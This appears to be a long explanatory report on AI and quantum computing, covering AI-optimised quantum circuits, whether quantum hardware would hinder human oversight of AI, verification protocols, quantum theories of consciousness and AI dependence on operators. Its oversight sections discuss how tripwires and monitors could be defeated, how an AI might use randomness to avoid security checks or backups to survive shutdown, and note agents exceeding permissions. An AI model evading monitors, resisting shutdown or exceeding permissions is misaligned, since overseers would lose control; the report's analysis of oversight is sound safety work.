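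Most of the savings came from reorganising the computation, with little from trimming individual gates. In some circuits, the models replaced conditional arithmetic with operations that swap data between qubits. In others, they found ways to reconstruct intermediate results instead of storing them. The number of qubits needed to decode Hermitian codes, a family of error-correcting codes, fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. Decoding in superposition is the main step in Decoded Quantum Interferometry, the optimisation algorithm described earlier, so similar savings could make it more practical.

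The task suits language models because a program can check their work. Many resource-intensive parts of quantum algorithms are ordinary arithmetic carried out on a superposition. A classical computer can test the circuit for this arithmetic on one input at a time, without simulating the whole superposition.

The largest improvement factors call for some caution because they depend on the design used for comparison. An obscure task may have had only one published circuit, which nobody had tried hard to improve. The factoring circuit is a tougher test because researchers have refined it for decades. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) reports that language models also helped reduce the resources this circuit needs.

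In chemistry, The Quantum Insider's *Researchers* (2026) reports on a model that designs circuits for preparing a molecule's lowest energy state. The model designs each circuit in one step, thousands of times faster than a standard method that builds the circuit gradually, and its circuits were at least as accurate in benchmark tests. The researchers ran one on Helios for the drug molecule imipramine. The reported speedup is in designing the circuit, not in running it on the quantum computer.

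All of these systems improve the implementation of known algorithms. None has discovered a new quantum speed-up for AI, so their work reduces the resources needed for the simulations in the table but leaves the last row empty.

### Whether there is a self-reinforcing loop

A feedback loop would need AI to improve quantum computers and quantum computers to improve AI. There is good evidence for the first half. The decoders save qubits, the language models save qubits and gates, and other AI systems help calibrate the machines.

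Work on what AI would need from quantum hardware consists mostly of proposals. Quantinuum's *Quantum Computers Will Make AI Better* describes representing words as lists of complex numbers, which fit naturally into a quantum circuit. This shows that a quantum computer can process language in an unusual way, but not that it gets better results than an ordinary language model. The neural decoders and language models in this section all run on classical chips.

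AlphaQubit comes closest to a counterexample, because it was trained partly on data from a quantum chip. But those data recorded the chip's own errors, and they made the network better only at correcting such errors.

Even a working loop might not speed up for long. On the surface code, Cascade is already close to the most accurate decoder available, so a more intelligent successor would have little left to gain. Circuits also can't shrink forever. Engineers still have to build machines with tens of thousands or millions of physical qubits, and better software won't remove most of that work. The indirect route that Sevilla and Moreno mention, through better materials and chips, could also form a loop, but each round would include laboratory tests and new factories and would probably take many years.

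So far, almost all the help has gone from AI to quantum computing. Nobody has yet reported an AI system that became better at designing quantum computers because its developers had used a quantum computer to train it. Such a system would be evidence of a feedback loop between the two technologies.

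## Whether people could inspect and check an AI that uses a quantum computer

An AI that used a quantum computer would do part of its work in states that nobody can read without disturbing them, so some writers fear that people could no longer see what such an AI was doing. People could still rerun a computation, record what enters and leaves the machine, and check the answer, because none of these requires reading the machine while it runs.

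### The "Quantum-AI control problem"

Mauritz Kop's essay on Futurium gives the most alarming version of this fear. Kop identifies himself in *A Principled Approach to Quantum Technology* (2025) as the founder of the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology. In an earlier Fortune article on the subject, Kop and Wadhwa (2023) argued that industrial disasters show the need to study the safety of whole systems, and that tools that assess risks separately miss the ones that arise when parts interact.

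In the Futurium essay, Kop adds chance outcomes and entanglement to the effect of observation as reasons why a quantum AI would be hard to monitor. He compares the inner states of a very advanced system to events beyond a black hole's horizon, which nobody outside can know. His proposals include:

- "Quantum-Resistant Constitutional AI". Constitutional AI trains a model to correct its own behaviour using a written list of principles. Kop fears that a quantum AI could search for loopholes in the list, so he wants developers to state the principles with more logical rigour and protect whatever enforces them.
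- An "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities and verify that countries keep their agreements.
- Research on explaining quantum models, on circuits that physically cannot carry out prohibited operations, and on "control via decoherence", a switch that would force the quantum processor into an ordinary classical state.
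- Human review of an AI's goals and major decisions, in place of step-by-step supervision.

Some of these concerns have little to do with quantum computing. Kop writes that a person cannot meaningfully oversee trillions of operations per second, but a single graphics processor from 2020 could already perform more than a hundred trillion. The error-corrected quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined would do about 10,500 multiplications per second. Using a quantum computer to search for loopholes also looks impractical, because it would have to run, in superposition, a program that recognises them. If the principles are written in ordinary language, that program would probably be a language model, which a quantum computer would run extremely slowly.

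The decoherence switch would be easy to build, since measuring all the qubits is enough to stop the quantum part of the system. But the classical part would keep running unless someone switched it off too.

### Obfuscation and isolation

Sevilla and Moreno make a more careful case in a paper they call exploratory. They had disagreed about whether existing alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI depended on quantum computing. To settle this, they reduced the physics to a few rules of thumb, two of which concern oversight. "Quantum obfuscation" means that no one can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is working. "Quantum isolation" means that a quantum computer cannot interact with the classical world without its state becoming at least partly classical.

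The reading problem is severe because there are so many amplitudes. Sixty qubits have about 10¹⁸, and storing them at 16 bytes each would take about 18 million terabytes. Estimating them all takes at least about one run per amplitude, and each run repeats the program up to the point being inspected. The table assumes a million runs per second, although IBM's random-circuit experiment reached only about 4,000.

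| Qubits | Amplitudes | Minimum time to estimate them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |

Checking whether the machine is in one particular state takes much less work. Sevilla and Moreno mention the swap test, which uses an extra qubit to compare two quantum states. Measuring this qubit gives 0 with probability (1 + s²)/2, where s is how much the states overlap. Identical states have s = 1 and always give 0, while completely different states have s = 0 and give 0 half the time. Completely different states would give 0 in twenty tests in a row only about once in a million attempts. The test destroys the state each time, and the overseer needs a quantum computer that can prepare the expected state.

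### Tripwires, blinding and leaks

Sevilla and Moreno reviewed three research agendas in AI alignment and found that most of the work was about designing an AI's incentives. They expected quantum hardware to make little difference to that work, but thought it might matter for active oversight, in which people monitor a running system and step in if something looks wrong.

A tripwire is a mechanism that raises an alarm or blocks the system when an AI tries to cheat on the measure used to reward it. Quantum obfuscation could defeat tripwires that depend on looking inside the model, because overseers could read the inputs and outputs of each quantum subroutine but not the steps in between. On a classical machine, data that nobody can interpret might be a warning sign, but unreadable states are normal on a quantum computer, so overseers could not treat them as evidence of bad intent. Sevilla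 and Moreno add that a misaligned AI might have easier, purely classical ways to keep secrets.

They also sketch a tripwire that would work inside the superposition. The program would contain an extra qubit that changes from 0 to 1 in any branch of the computation where something forbidden happens. If no branch changes it, reading that qubit gives 0 and does not disturb the computation. If forbidden branches have a total probability of 1 per cent, the qubit reads 1 about once in a hundred readings, and each reading of 0 removes those branches from the superposition. Error correction already relies on measurements of this kind.

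Deciding what to forbid is the harder problem. A quantum search starts with every candidate in superposition, including the harmful ones, so a monitor that flags harmful plans could raise an alarm during an innocent search. The candidate the search returns matters more, and it is an ordinary string of bits that people can examine before anyone acts on it.

Adversarial blinding means keeping certain facts from an AI, such as how its reward is calculated, so that it can't learn to cheat. Quantum computers might help overseers do this, provided that only the overseers have them. A quantum computer can easily produce some patterns of random numbers that would take a classical computer exponentially long to produce. Sevilla and Moreno suggest that a classical AI would have difficulty predicting a reward based on such a pattern.

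The same advantage could help with informed oversight, in which a checker must keep up with an increasingly capable system. A checker with a quantum computer could quickly perform some tests that the AI could not reproduce in any reasonable time. An AI that people already trusted might also use the quantum computer to design and check a stronger successor, which would have no quantum computer during the check. Sevilla and Moreno don't know whether developers could enforce that restriction. The advantage also applies only to problems that quantum computers solve much faster, and judging whether a business plan is honest, for example, is not known to be one of them.

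Contact with the outside world makes part of a quantum state classical, but Sevilla and Moreno argue that an overseer can't use this to detect an AI's side effects, meaning its unexpected actions in that world. A qubit can have a definite value without any contact, because its value is the same in every branch of the computation. And measuring a state to find out whether it has collapsed makes it collapse. They also reject the idea that a quantum computer is a natural prison for an AI, because isolation protects the superposition but doesn't stop information from getting out once the superposition no longer matters.

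### Rerunning the program and keeping records

A quantum program is an ordinary file that lists gates and measurements. If its input is also classical, people can rerun it and prepare the same state as often as they like. Suppose an AI got a number from a quantum processor and acted on it. The record would contain the program and the number. Investigators could rerun the program 10,000 times to learn whether that number was typical or a one-in-a-thousand result, which they could not learn from the original run alone.

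In a hybrid system, all data passing between the classical computer and the quantum processor is classical, so operators can log it. The logs would be small. By Holevo's bound, a 100-qubit processor finishing 4,000 runs per second could output at most 400,000 bits per second, not counting its error-correction checks, and a typical video stream carries more than that. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that an agent made only of quantum states would conflict with the no-cloning theorem when it needed to copy information about its surroundings, which is a reason to expect any AI agent to have some classical part.

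The no-cloning theorem also limits the AI itself. *Quantum AGI* (2025) points out that a quantum AI could not simply read an unknown quantum program inside itself, change it and write it back. Any part of the AI that existed only as an unknown quantum state would therefore be hard for the AI to copy or revise, and hard for people to inspect.

Some computations could not be rerun exactly. If a quantum sensor passed an unmeasured state to the computer, nobody could recreate that exact input. Quantum oracle sketching has a similar problem, because it saves memory by discarding each piece of data after use. Operators who wanted to repeat a run exactly would have to store the data, which would undo the memory saving. They could use fresh data from the same source, but that would not reproduce a decision caused by one unusual batch.

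Operators also might not understand what they had recorded. They could read every gate in a billion-gate file without understanding what the program does, just as they can read a neural network's billion weights without understanding the network. If an AI designed the program, people might have to rely on another program to explain it.

### Many properties from few measurements

Overseers rarely need all 10¹⁸ amplitudes. *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (Huang, Kueng and Preskill, 2020) describes a method called classical shadows, which lets researchers measure a quantum state first and choose later which properties to estimate.

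In one version, a researcher prepares the state, measures each qubit in a randomly chosen way (X, Y or Z), records the choices and results, and repeats this many times. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often qubits 3 and 7 agree when both are measured in Z. Each qubit has a one-in-three chance of getting that measurement, so about one run in nine is useful. After 90,000 runs, about 10,000 are useful, and the estimate is typically off by about 1 per cent. At 4,000 runs per second, this would take about 23 seconds.

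Those 90,000 runs are also enough to estimate every other property of a pair of qubits. Sixty qubits form 1,770 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of measurements, which makes 15,930 properties. Huang and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed to estimate M such properties grows only with the logarithm of M, so going from a thousand properties to a million only doubles the number of runs. For a given M, that number doesn't depend on how many qubits the machine has.

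The number of runs needed depends on how many qubits each property involves. For a property of all sixty at once, only about one run in 3⁶⁰, or 4 × 10²⁸, would have the right combination of measurements. A researcher who knew the question beforehand could measure the property directly and reach the same 1 per cent accuracy in about 10,000 runs. Huang and colleagues showed that methods that measure one copy of the state at a time can't avoid this kind of increase in runs. Overseers with a quantum memory could sometimes use fewer runs by measuring two copies together, as in the Sycamore experiments.

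Another version applies a random sequence of Clifford gates to all the qubits before measuring them. It can estimate how close the state is to any expected state, or to each of a very large number of candidate states, and a larger machine does not require more runs. This would be a good way to detect a machine that was faulty or running the wrong program.

It would be less useful for discovering an AI's intentions. Overseers would need a list of the properties of the state that indicate a harmful plan, and nobody has one. A plan might also depend on correlations among many qubits, which the random measurements of single qubits estimate poorly.

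### Explaining what a quantum model does

Researchers have started to adapt methods that explain neural networks so that they work on trainable quantum circuits. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the no-cloning theorem limits what these models can do more than it limits what people can explain about them. Some methods change or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. They don't require looking inside the model, so they also work on quantum models.

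Methods for finding which input features affect the output take many more runs on a quantum circuit than on a neural network, because the circuit's output is an average over repeated measurements. With 20 input features and 10,000 runs for each estimate, removing each feature in turn takes 210,000 runs, including those for the original input, or about 50 seconds at 4,000 runs per second. This method fails if removing a feature changes the output by too little to measure. Methods based on slopes have the same problem when the circuit has a barren plateau, where the slopes are close to zero.

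Methods that explain a decision by tracing it through a model's layers are the hardest to apply to quantum models. A neural network's intermediate values are available as soon as it calculates them, but storing intermediate information from a quantum circuit destroys the computation. Gil-Fuster and colleagues designed a quantum version of one such method, but it would need an impractical amount of classical memory for large circuits.

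Quantum models also have properties that make them easier to explain. Gates act linearly on amplitudes, and in a common type of trainable circuit, the output is always a sum of sine and cosine waves with known frequencies. This function is smooth, so a small change in the input doesn't cause an abrupt change in the explanation, which can happen with many neural networks. *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* (Gili and Bradshaw, 2026) urges researchers to design models that people can understand from the start, rather than imitate large neural networks and try to explain them later. Researchers still have time to do this because quantum models don't yet do useful work. But developers might abandon such designs if opaque ones performed better.

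### Checking an answer without following the work

For some problems, people can check whether a result is correct without seeing how the computer reached it. For example, anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. If a quantum computer produces a delivery schedule, a classical program can add up the cost and look for broken rules, although this won't show whether a better schedule exists.

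Other results, such as a calculation of how a disturbance spreads through a large system, cannot be checked by multiplication. Researchers can repeat the work on another quantum computer, or build a test into the circuit, as IBM and the University of Chicago did to estimate the accuracy of their random circuits. In 2004, Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could check any efficient quantum computation using only messages exchanged with the quantum computer. Early methods required either a small quantum device for the checker or two entangled quantum computers that could not communicate with each other.

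Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that a classical checker and a single quantum computer are enough, under one assumption. The assumption is that quantum computers can't efficiently solve a problem called learning with errors, which is to find the unknowns in a system of equations when someone has changed each result by a small random amount. The protocol works roughly as follows:

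1. The checker turns the claimed answer into a long list of small tests on a quantum state. If the answer is right, some state does well on the tests. If it is wrong, every state does measurably worse. Each test needs only the usual measurement for 0 or 1, or the same measurement after a Hadamard gate.
2. For each qubit, the checker sends instructions for a scrambling function and keeps a secret key. Some of the functions give every output from exactly one input, and the others give each output from two inputs. The quantum computer can't tell which kind it has received.
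3. The quantum computer prepares its state, entangles each qubit with inputs to the function, measures the function's output and sends this output back. This commits it to a state.
4. The checker randomly chooses between testing whether the quantum computer can produce a valid input for the output it sent, and asking for a measurement after Hadamard gates.
5. The checker uses the secret keys to decode the results and performs the small tests from step 1.

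The type of function determines which measurement the checker gets. A one-input function fixes the qubit as 0 or 1, and the checker can use the key to read that value from the output. A two-input function preserves the superposition, so the later Hadamard measurement still works, but its result is scrambled until the checker decodes it. The quantum computer can't tailor false answers to the measurement because it has no information about which measurement the checker will obtain.

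Mahadev proved that a checker can be confident in a quantum result without reading the state that produced it, but the method requires a large amount of extra quantum work. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) estimates that this work grows as the cube of the number of gates. A program with a million gates would need on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about 300,000 years at 10 microseconds each, not counting the additional work required by the cryptography.

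### Cheaper and gentler checks

Later research has reduced this overhead. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) removed the back-and-forth between the two computers, but it requires some preparation beforehand and relies on an idealised assumption about scrambling functions. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations in Linear Time* (2022) made the overhead proportional to the size of the computation, but only for quantum programs described in a different way, and translating ordinary circuits into that form adds work.

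Holler and Natarajan achieved nearly proportional growth for ordinary circuits in September 2026. In their protocol, the checker uses only classical messages to give the quantum computer random qubits whose states only the checker knows. The checker can then mix test runs with real ones. Because the quantum computer can't distinguish between them, it can't falsify the real runs without risking failure on the tests. Earlier protocols of this kind used two separate machines, which this one replaces with encryption.

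A program with a million gates would take about a million operations multiplied by an overhead that depends on the level of security. That overhead could still be very large, because part of the quantum computation has to run on encrypted data. The number of messages the computers exchange also grows with the length of the program, whereas it is fixed in Mahadev's protocol. A company might pay for this to check an important scientific result, but probably not for every call an AI makes to a quantum processor.

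Kop's point about observation is too broad, because someone can sometimes confirm a fact about a quantum state without spoiling it. The proof of a claim can itself be a quantum state, and earlier classical protocols for checking it used up many copies. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) gives a protocol that needs only one. If a quantum checker would almost certainly have accepted the state, the classical checker will too, and the state survives almost unchanged. This depends on the checker following the rules and on a somewhat stronger assumption about learning with errors than the basic one.

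All of these protocols rely on cryptographic assumptions. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) reports that no known protocol can check every efficient quantum computation on a single machine without such assumptions, though it gives one that does so for a specially constructed problem. *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025) describes an option that instead assumes the quantum computer has limited memory.

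Checking a quantum computation can show that the computer gave the right answer to a given question, which helps if the machine is faulty or its owner is dishonest. For AI oversight, the larger limit is that overseers can't use the check to determine whether the AI had a good reason to ask the question or what it will do with the answer, and an AI planning something harmful could use a correctly verified simulation.

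### Current AI is readable and still hard to understand

Developers can read everything in a neural network running on ordinary chips, copy it, stop it halfway through a calculation, change one number and run it again. But Gil-Fuster and colleagues class the most powerful networks as black boxes. They describe models that get good results by relying on accidental features of the training data, and then fail on new data. Reading every weight doesn't automatically reveal this flaw.

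Other difficulties in overseeing AI do not come from quantum processors and would remain even if those processors were readable. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that oversight ultimately depends on human judgement, and that people are becoming its weak point as AI systems produce longer and more complex work. Developers can use other AI systems to help, but nobody has verified that these AI overseers are themselves aligned, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies as a central gap in this approach.

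Quantum hardware could still make AI harder to inspect. Much research on how neural networks work starts from the numbers they compute between input and output, and researchers couldn't read those numbers for any reasoning done in superposition. The loss would be small for an AI that occasionally sends a chemistry problem to a quantum processor. It would be serious for an AI that made most of its decisions on quantum hardware, but no known algorithm would make such an AI worth building.

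In an online discussion of Sevilla and Moreno's paper, one reader objected that its focus on overseeing AI by reading the computer's state was misplaced, though he had nothing against writing a program to report on what a model is doing. He thought it more important to ask how quantum computers would change machine learning, and guessed that their main use would be quantum annealing on problems of a few hundred to a few thousand bits. One author replied that they didn't really disagree. He too thought it more important to understand how a program will operate and to shape its incentives, and he expected quantum computing mainly to affect when advanced AI arrives.

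The exchange supports the paper's main conclusion, but one reason for that conclusion has weakened. Sevilla and Moreno gave active oversight low priority partly because most alignment research in 2019 concerned incentives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* now lists monitoring untrusted systems as a research frontier, including monitoring by people working with weaker but more trusted AI. Much of that monitoring could examine what a system writes and does, which people can observe regardless of the hardware it runs on.

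## Whether quantum hardware would make AI more or less dependent on people

People who say that a quantum AI would be independent may mean that it would have free will, so that the laws of physics would not settle its choices in advance. Or they may mean that it could act without its operators, or against them. Neither requires the other, since a program without free will could copy itself to stolen servers, and a machine with free will might still need its operators to supply its electricity.

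### Superposition as a moment of choice

Spiropulu and Neven's claim about free will comes from *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, *Entropy*, 2024). The paper modifies Roger Penrose's idea that a conscious moment occurs when gravity makes a superposition collapse. It leaves out gravity and proposes that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms instead. The proposal relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in its own branch of reality. In each branch, the system experiences one definite outcome.

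They give examples with three qubits that start at 000. If gates turn them into 111, the qubits experience nothing, because no superposition has formed. If gates produce a superposition of 100, 010 and 001, the system experiences one of the three, with a probability equal to its squared amplitude. If one qubit enters a superposition of its own while the other two become entangled, there are two separate experiences. On this view, entanglement combines many sensations into a single experience.

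The authors reversed the timing because they thought Penrose's version would allow messages to travel faster than light. If measuring one of several distant entangled qubits gave all of them an experience, someone could use that to send a signal. One referee called this concern ill-founded in the published reviews of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*. The proposal could still be right even if that reason for it is wrong.

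Taken literally, the proposal also covers much more than quantum computers. Electrons in an ordinary chip enter superpositions all the time, so the chip would be full of tiny experiences. Neven and colleagues accept that a physical system may contain many very simple minds. They therefore need some other difference between ordinary and quantum AI, perhaps that engineers design ordinary chips so that these superpositions don't affect the result of a calculation.

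### The argument from pleasure and pain

Neven and colleagues argue for free will from evolution. Behaviour that keeps an organism alive tends to feel good, and behaviour that endangers it tends to feel bad. If physics fixed an organism's behaviour in advance, they say, its feelings would make no difference to what it did, so natural selection would not have matched the two. The same would be true if its behaviour were random.

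They compare sex, which usually feels good, with childbirth, which usually hurts. A species needs both to survive, but they argue that for most of human evolution only sex involved a choice. They infer that feelings exist to influence choices, and suggest that an organism may have some freedom over which outcome it experiences next. They cannot yet say whether nature uses this possibility.

The argument's weak step is the claim that feelings could not matter in a deterministic organism. A temperature reading affects what a thermostat does, although the thermostat has no free will. If pain is a brain process that makes an animal pull its foot out of a fire, animals that feel pain when burned will survive more often, even if physics determines every movement. The argument works only for someone who already believes that feelings are separate from the brain processes that cause behaviour.

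### The xenon experiments

The decisive test would be to entangle part of a person's brain with a quantum computer and ask whether the person's experience became richer. No existing technology can do this. An easier experiment would let two qubits interact only through a piece of living tissue. If the qubits became entangled, describing the tissue would require quantum mechanics.

Neven and colleagues want to start with something even simpler, the anaesthetic gas xenon. Its isotopes have the same number of electrons, and so nearly the same chemistry, but different numbers of neutrons. The nuclei of some isotopes also have spin, a quantum property that makes them behave like tiny magnets.

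In 2018, Li and co-workers tested four xenon isotopes on 80 mice, 20 per isotope, to find the dose at which half the mice could no longer roll back onto their feet. Xenon is too weak to do this alone at normal pressure, so the mice also breathed a little isoflurane, another anaesthetic, and the team calculated xenon's contribution. The two isotopes with nuclear spin were about 30 per cent less potent than the two without. Mass is an unlikely explanation, since xenon-131, which has spin, and xenon-132, which doesn't, differ in mass by less than 1 per cent.

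Neven and his co-authors suggest that the spins might join superpositions in the brain and enrich conscious experience, which would counteract the anaesthetic. They write that two out of three biomedical experiments can't be reproduced, so they planned to repeat this one on fruit flies and brain organoids, small lab-grown clumps of human nerve tissue.

Spiropulu and Neven report that early, "still unpublished" data again show that isotopes differ in potency. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, also says the results are forthcoming. Until they appear, the evidence comes mainly from the 80 mice. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, call the effect in mice surprisingly strong and note that nobody had proposed a rigorous molecular mechanism for it.

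Isotopes of an anaesthetic could differ in strength without any large superposition in the brain. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) discusses radical pairs, which are pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron. A nearby nuclear spin can change how often such a pair reacts, which could alter the anaesthetic's strength. The isotopes might also differ in how the body absorbs them or how they bind to proteins.

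A related experiment found no effect of nuclear spin. Researchers deepened the anaesthesia of mice by lowering the calcium in their brains, then reversed this by injecting either calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, or calcium-40, which has none. The two worked equally well. The experiment tested a different theory, in which clusters of calcium and phosphate store quantum information in the brain, so it doesn't contradict the xenon result.

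If larger experiments confirm the xenon effect, they will show that a quantum property of a nucleus can influence anaesthesia. That would be remarkable, but it would not show that experience begins when a superposition forms, and it would provide no evidence about free will.

### Other quantum theories of consciousness

Ma and Wang ask whether the process proposed by a quantum theory of consciousness could survive in the brain, whether experiments could distinguish it from classical explanations, and whether the theory explains why the process should feel like anything. They find that none of the three research programmes they examine fully answers the last question.

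The Penrose–Hameroff theory, which places the process in microtubules, has the most experimental work behind it. One early estimate was that a superposition there would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Later experiments on microtubules outside the body suggest about 10⁻⁸ seconds, still about ten million times shorter than the roughly tenth of a second it takes to see a scene. Rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules were harder to anaesthetise. This suggests that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but they could do so without any quantum computation.

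Another programme relies on brain scans by Kerskens and colleagues, who detected a signal in step with the heartbeat and interpreted it as a sign of entanglement. Critics think ordinary blood flow could produce the signal. Ma and Wang know of no independent, peer-reviewed replication.

### Three things an agent has to do

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell come close to concluding the opposite, that an agent needs classical parts. They define a purely quantum system as one that no measurement or outside disturbance ever turns classical. They assume that the agent's surroundings consist of unknown quantum states.

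They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus. The exercise is worth +5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking scores −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, walking has an expected score of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if it scores above −3.

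To build the model, the agent must copy information from its surroundings, but the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The agent could instead move the state into its own memory. The state would then no longer be in the surroundings, so the model would describe something the agent can no longer act on.

To compare actions, the agent has to try each one on a fresh copy of its model. Approximate copying is possible, but the quality of the copies falls as their number rises. Physicists measure this quality by fidelity, the probability that a copy would pass a test for being the original. The best method gives a fidelity of 0.83 for two copies, 0.78 for three and 0.70 for ten, and approaches 0.67 for very large numbers. A state picked at random would score 0.5 on average. The agent therefore has less accurate information about each action when it compares more of them.

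Adlam and colleagues then simplify the problem by assuming that the surroundings contain as many identical copies as the agent wants. Suppose the agent wants a qubit to be 0 and can either leave it alone or flip it, which swaps the two amplitudes. It tries each action on a separate copy and uses the results to control what happens to a third. If the qubits are definitely 1, leaving one alone fails and flipping one succeeds, so the circuit flips the third qubit and the agent always gets a 0.

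Now suppose that each qubit would give 0 with probability 3/4. Leaving the third qubit alone is then the better action and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. But the results of both trials are now superpositions, and gates act on each part of a superposition separately, a property called linearity. The circuit therefore leaves the third qubit alone in one part, flips it in another, and applies a mixture of the two actions in the rest. The overall chance of success is 62.5 per cent, which is lower than if the agent had done nothing.

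The paper also calculates how four such circuits would perform on 26 different states. The average fidelity with the desired state was about two-thirds. A circuit that tested both actions did no better on average than one that tested only the flip.

The argument from linearity is weaker than it looks, because these circuits try each action only once. If the surroundings supplied unlimited copies, the agent could try each action 25 times and count the successes in superposition, without measuring anything. In the example, leaving the qubit alone would succeed about 19 times and flipping it about 6 times. The totals would favour the right action with a probability above 99.9 per cent, which brings the overall success rate very close to 75 per cent. Linearity therefore prevents the agent from choosing perfectly in every case, but the agent could still choose reliably. The lack of copies is the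 more serious obstacle, and the paper describes a world full of identical copies as contrived.

### Why a hybrid AI escapes the result

An agent can copy the states it receives if it knows in advance which set of clearly distinguishable states to expect, such as the zeros and ones of a text file. Adlam and colleagues show that this lets the agent meet all three conditions perfectly, and they call this case the classical limit. A quantum computer that read ordinary text could therefore run an agent, but it would be acting as a very slow classical computer.

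Real quantum computers also rely on classical controls, and a hybrid AI could keep its model of the world, its plans and its records in ordinary memory. The argument doesn't rule out such an agent, so it gives no reason to think people would be safe from one.

The argument by Adlam, McQueen and Waegell doesn't refute the *Entropy* proposal about free will, because the two groups define "agency" differently. Neven and his co-authors mean a freedom to influence which outcome occurs. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell mean the ability to plan, which their definition allows whether or not the universe is deterministic. Their argument does raise a problem for combining the two definitions. If a conscious experience is a quantum state that nothing can copy, an agent can't put it into memory or use it to compare several plans.

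Adlam and her co-authors raise a similar problem for the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that free choices occur when people are torn between two options and random events in the brain help settle the choice. Someone undecided between two options often thinks of a third. Adlam and her co-authors ask how a person could do this while in a superposition of two intentions, since the third option would require a new model of the world. They leave this as an open challenge.

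### What randomness adds

Spiropulu and Neven say that an AI gains no real agency from throwing a digital die. The same objection seems to apply to measuring a qubit. The qubit from the start of this report, with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, should give 0 about 360,000 times in a million measurements, give or take 480, as a weighted die would. If an AI could choose the results and slightly preferred 0, choosing it 37 per cent of the time, the count would be about 10,000 too high and engineers would easily notice.

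Neven and colleagues propose looking for a preference of this kind. They would link a brain to a quantum computer and check whether pleasant states occurred more often than unpleasant ones. They also point out that with about 100 qubits, nobody could calculate the expected probabilities in general, so an outside observer couldn't predict the system even statistically. A preference might therefore go unnoticed. Free will could be hidden in such a system, but this gives no reason to think that it is.

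Quantum randomness doesn't help an AI act against its operators either. Language models already choose their words partly at random, and operators can still record what they write and switch them off. If an AI needed to be unpredictable, for example to avoid a regular security check, it could use the random number generator in an ordinary chip.

To be independent in practice, an AI needs computing power, access to networks and usually money, and it has to stop people from taking these away. None of this requires quantum hardware. In 2026, developers reported several cases in which AI agents running on ordinary hardware exceeded their permissions.

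Grabowska and Gunia, summarizing Bostrom's work, write that one advantage of digital minds over brains is that a program can have any number of backups. Switching off one copy then leaves the others running. A hybrid AI could back up its classical part and the instructions for its quantum programs. But if it lost its quantum computer, it would lose any unmeasured quantum state, and it couldn't run those programs until it found another quantum computer.

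### What keeps a quantum computer running

Quantum hardware might make AI more dependent on people because it can be hard to keep cold. In its 2019 experiment, Google kept the 53 working qubits of its superconducting Sycamore chip less than 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. The whole system used about 26 kilowatts, less than a single modern rack of AI chips, so the refrigerator is a bigger problem than the electricity. Reaching such temperatures usually takes helium-3, a rare form of helium that comes mostly from the decay of tritium, which governments produced for nuclear weapons. Supplies are tight enough that in 2025 Bluefors, a leading maker of these refrigerators, agreed to buy helium-3 from a start-up that hopes to mine it on the Moon.

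Neutral-atom machines can hold their qubits without such a refrigerator, but they need lasers, a vacuum and a steady supply of atoms, because atoms keep escaping from the laser traps. In 2025, a Harvard-led group kept an array of more than 3,000 atoms running for over two hours by continually replacing lost atoms. Its system could prepare more than 30,000 new qubits per second.

Both kinds of machine also lose their calibration as temperatures, lasers and electronics change slightly, so a person or an automated system has to keep measuring the qubits and adjusting their control signals. Spiropulu and Neven compare setting up a new processor to tuning a complex musical instrument.

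Ordinary data centres also need power, cooling and technicians, but an AI that ran on ordinary chips could move more easily. If one provider cut it off, the same program could run in many other places. There are far fewer advanced quantum computers, and most customers reach them over the internet through the manufacturer or a cloud company, which can reject a program or close an account. Dependence on these providers comes from scarcity rather than quantum physics, so it would weaken as the machines became more common. It also wouldn't restrain an AI whose owner had a quantum computer.

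### AI that tunes the machine

AI has already taken over some calibration work. In 2024, Cao, Zhang and colleagues described a group of language-model agents that calibrated and operated a superconducting processor. The agents planned and ran experiments for hours on their own, and produced entangled states as good as those human scientists had achieved.

In 2025, Google researchers trained a program to correct for hardware drift by adjusting a quantum computer's control signals while it was running. Engineers normally stop the machine to recalibrate it, which would be impractical for a calculation that lasts days. The researchers trained the program on the checks that error correction already makes constantly on the qubits. When they deliberately made the hardware drift, the program kept the logical error rate about 3.5 times more stable. It also improved on the results of conventional calibration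 and expert tuning.

Programs like these reduce the need for specialists, but they can't replace a leaking pump or a broken laser. To run a quantum computer without people, an AI would also need robots for repairs, spare parts, and factories to make them.

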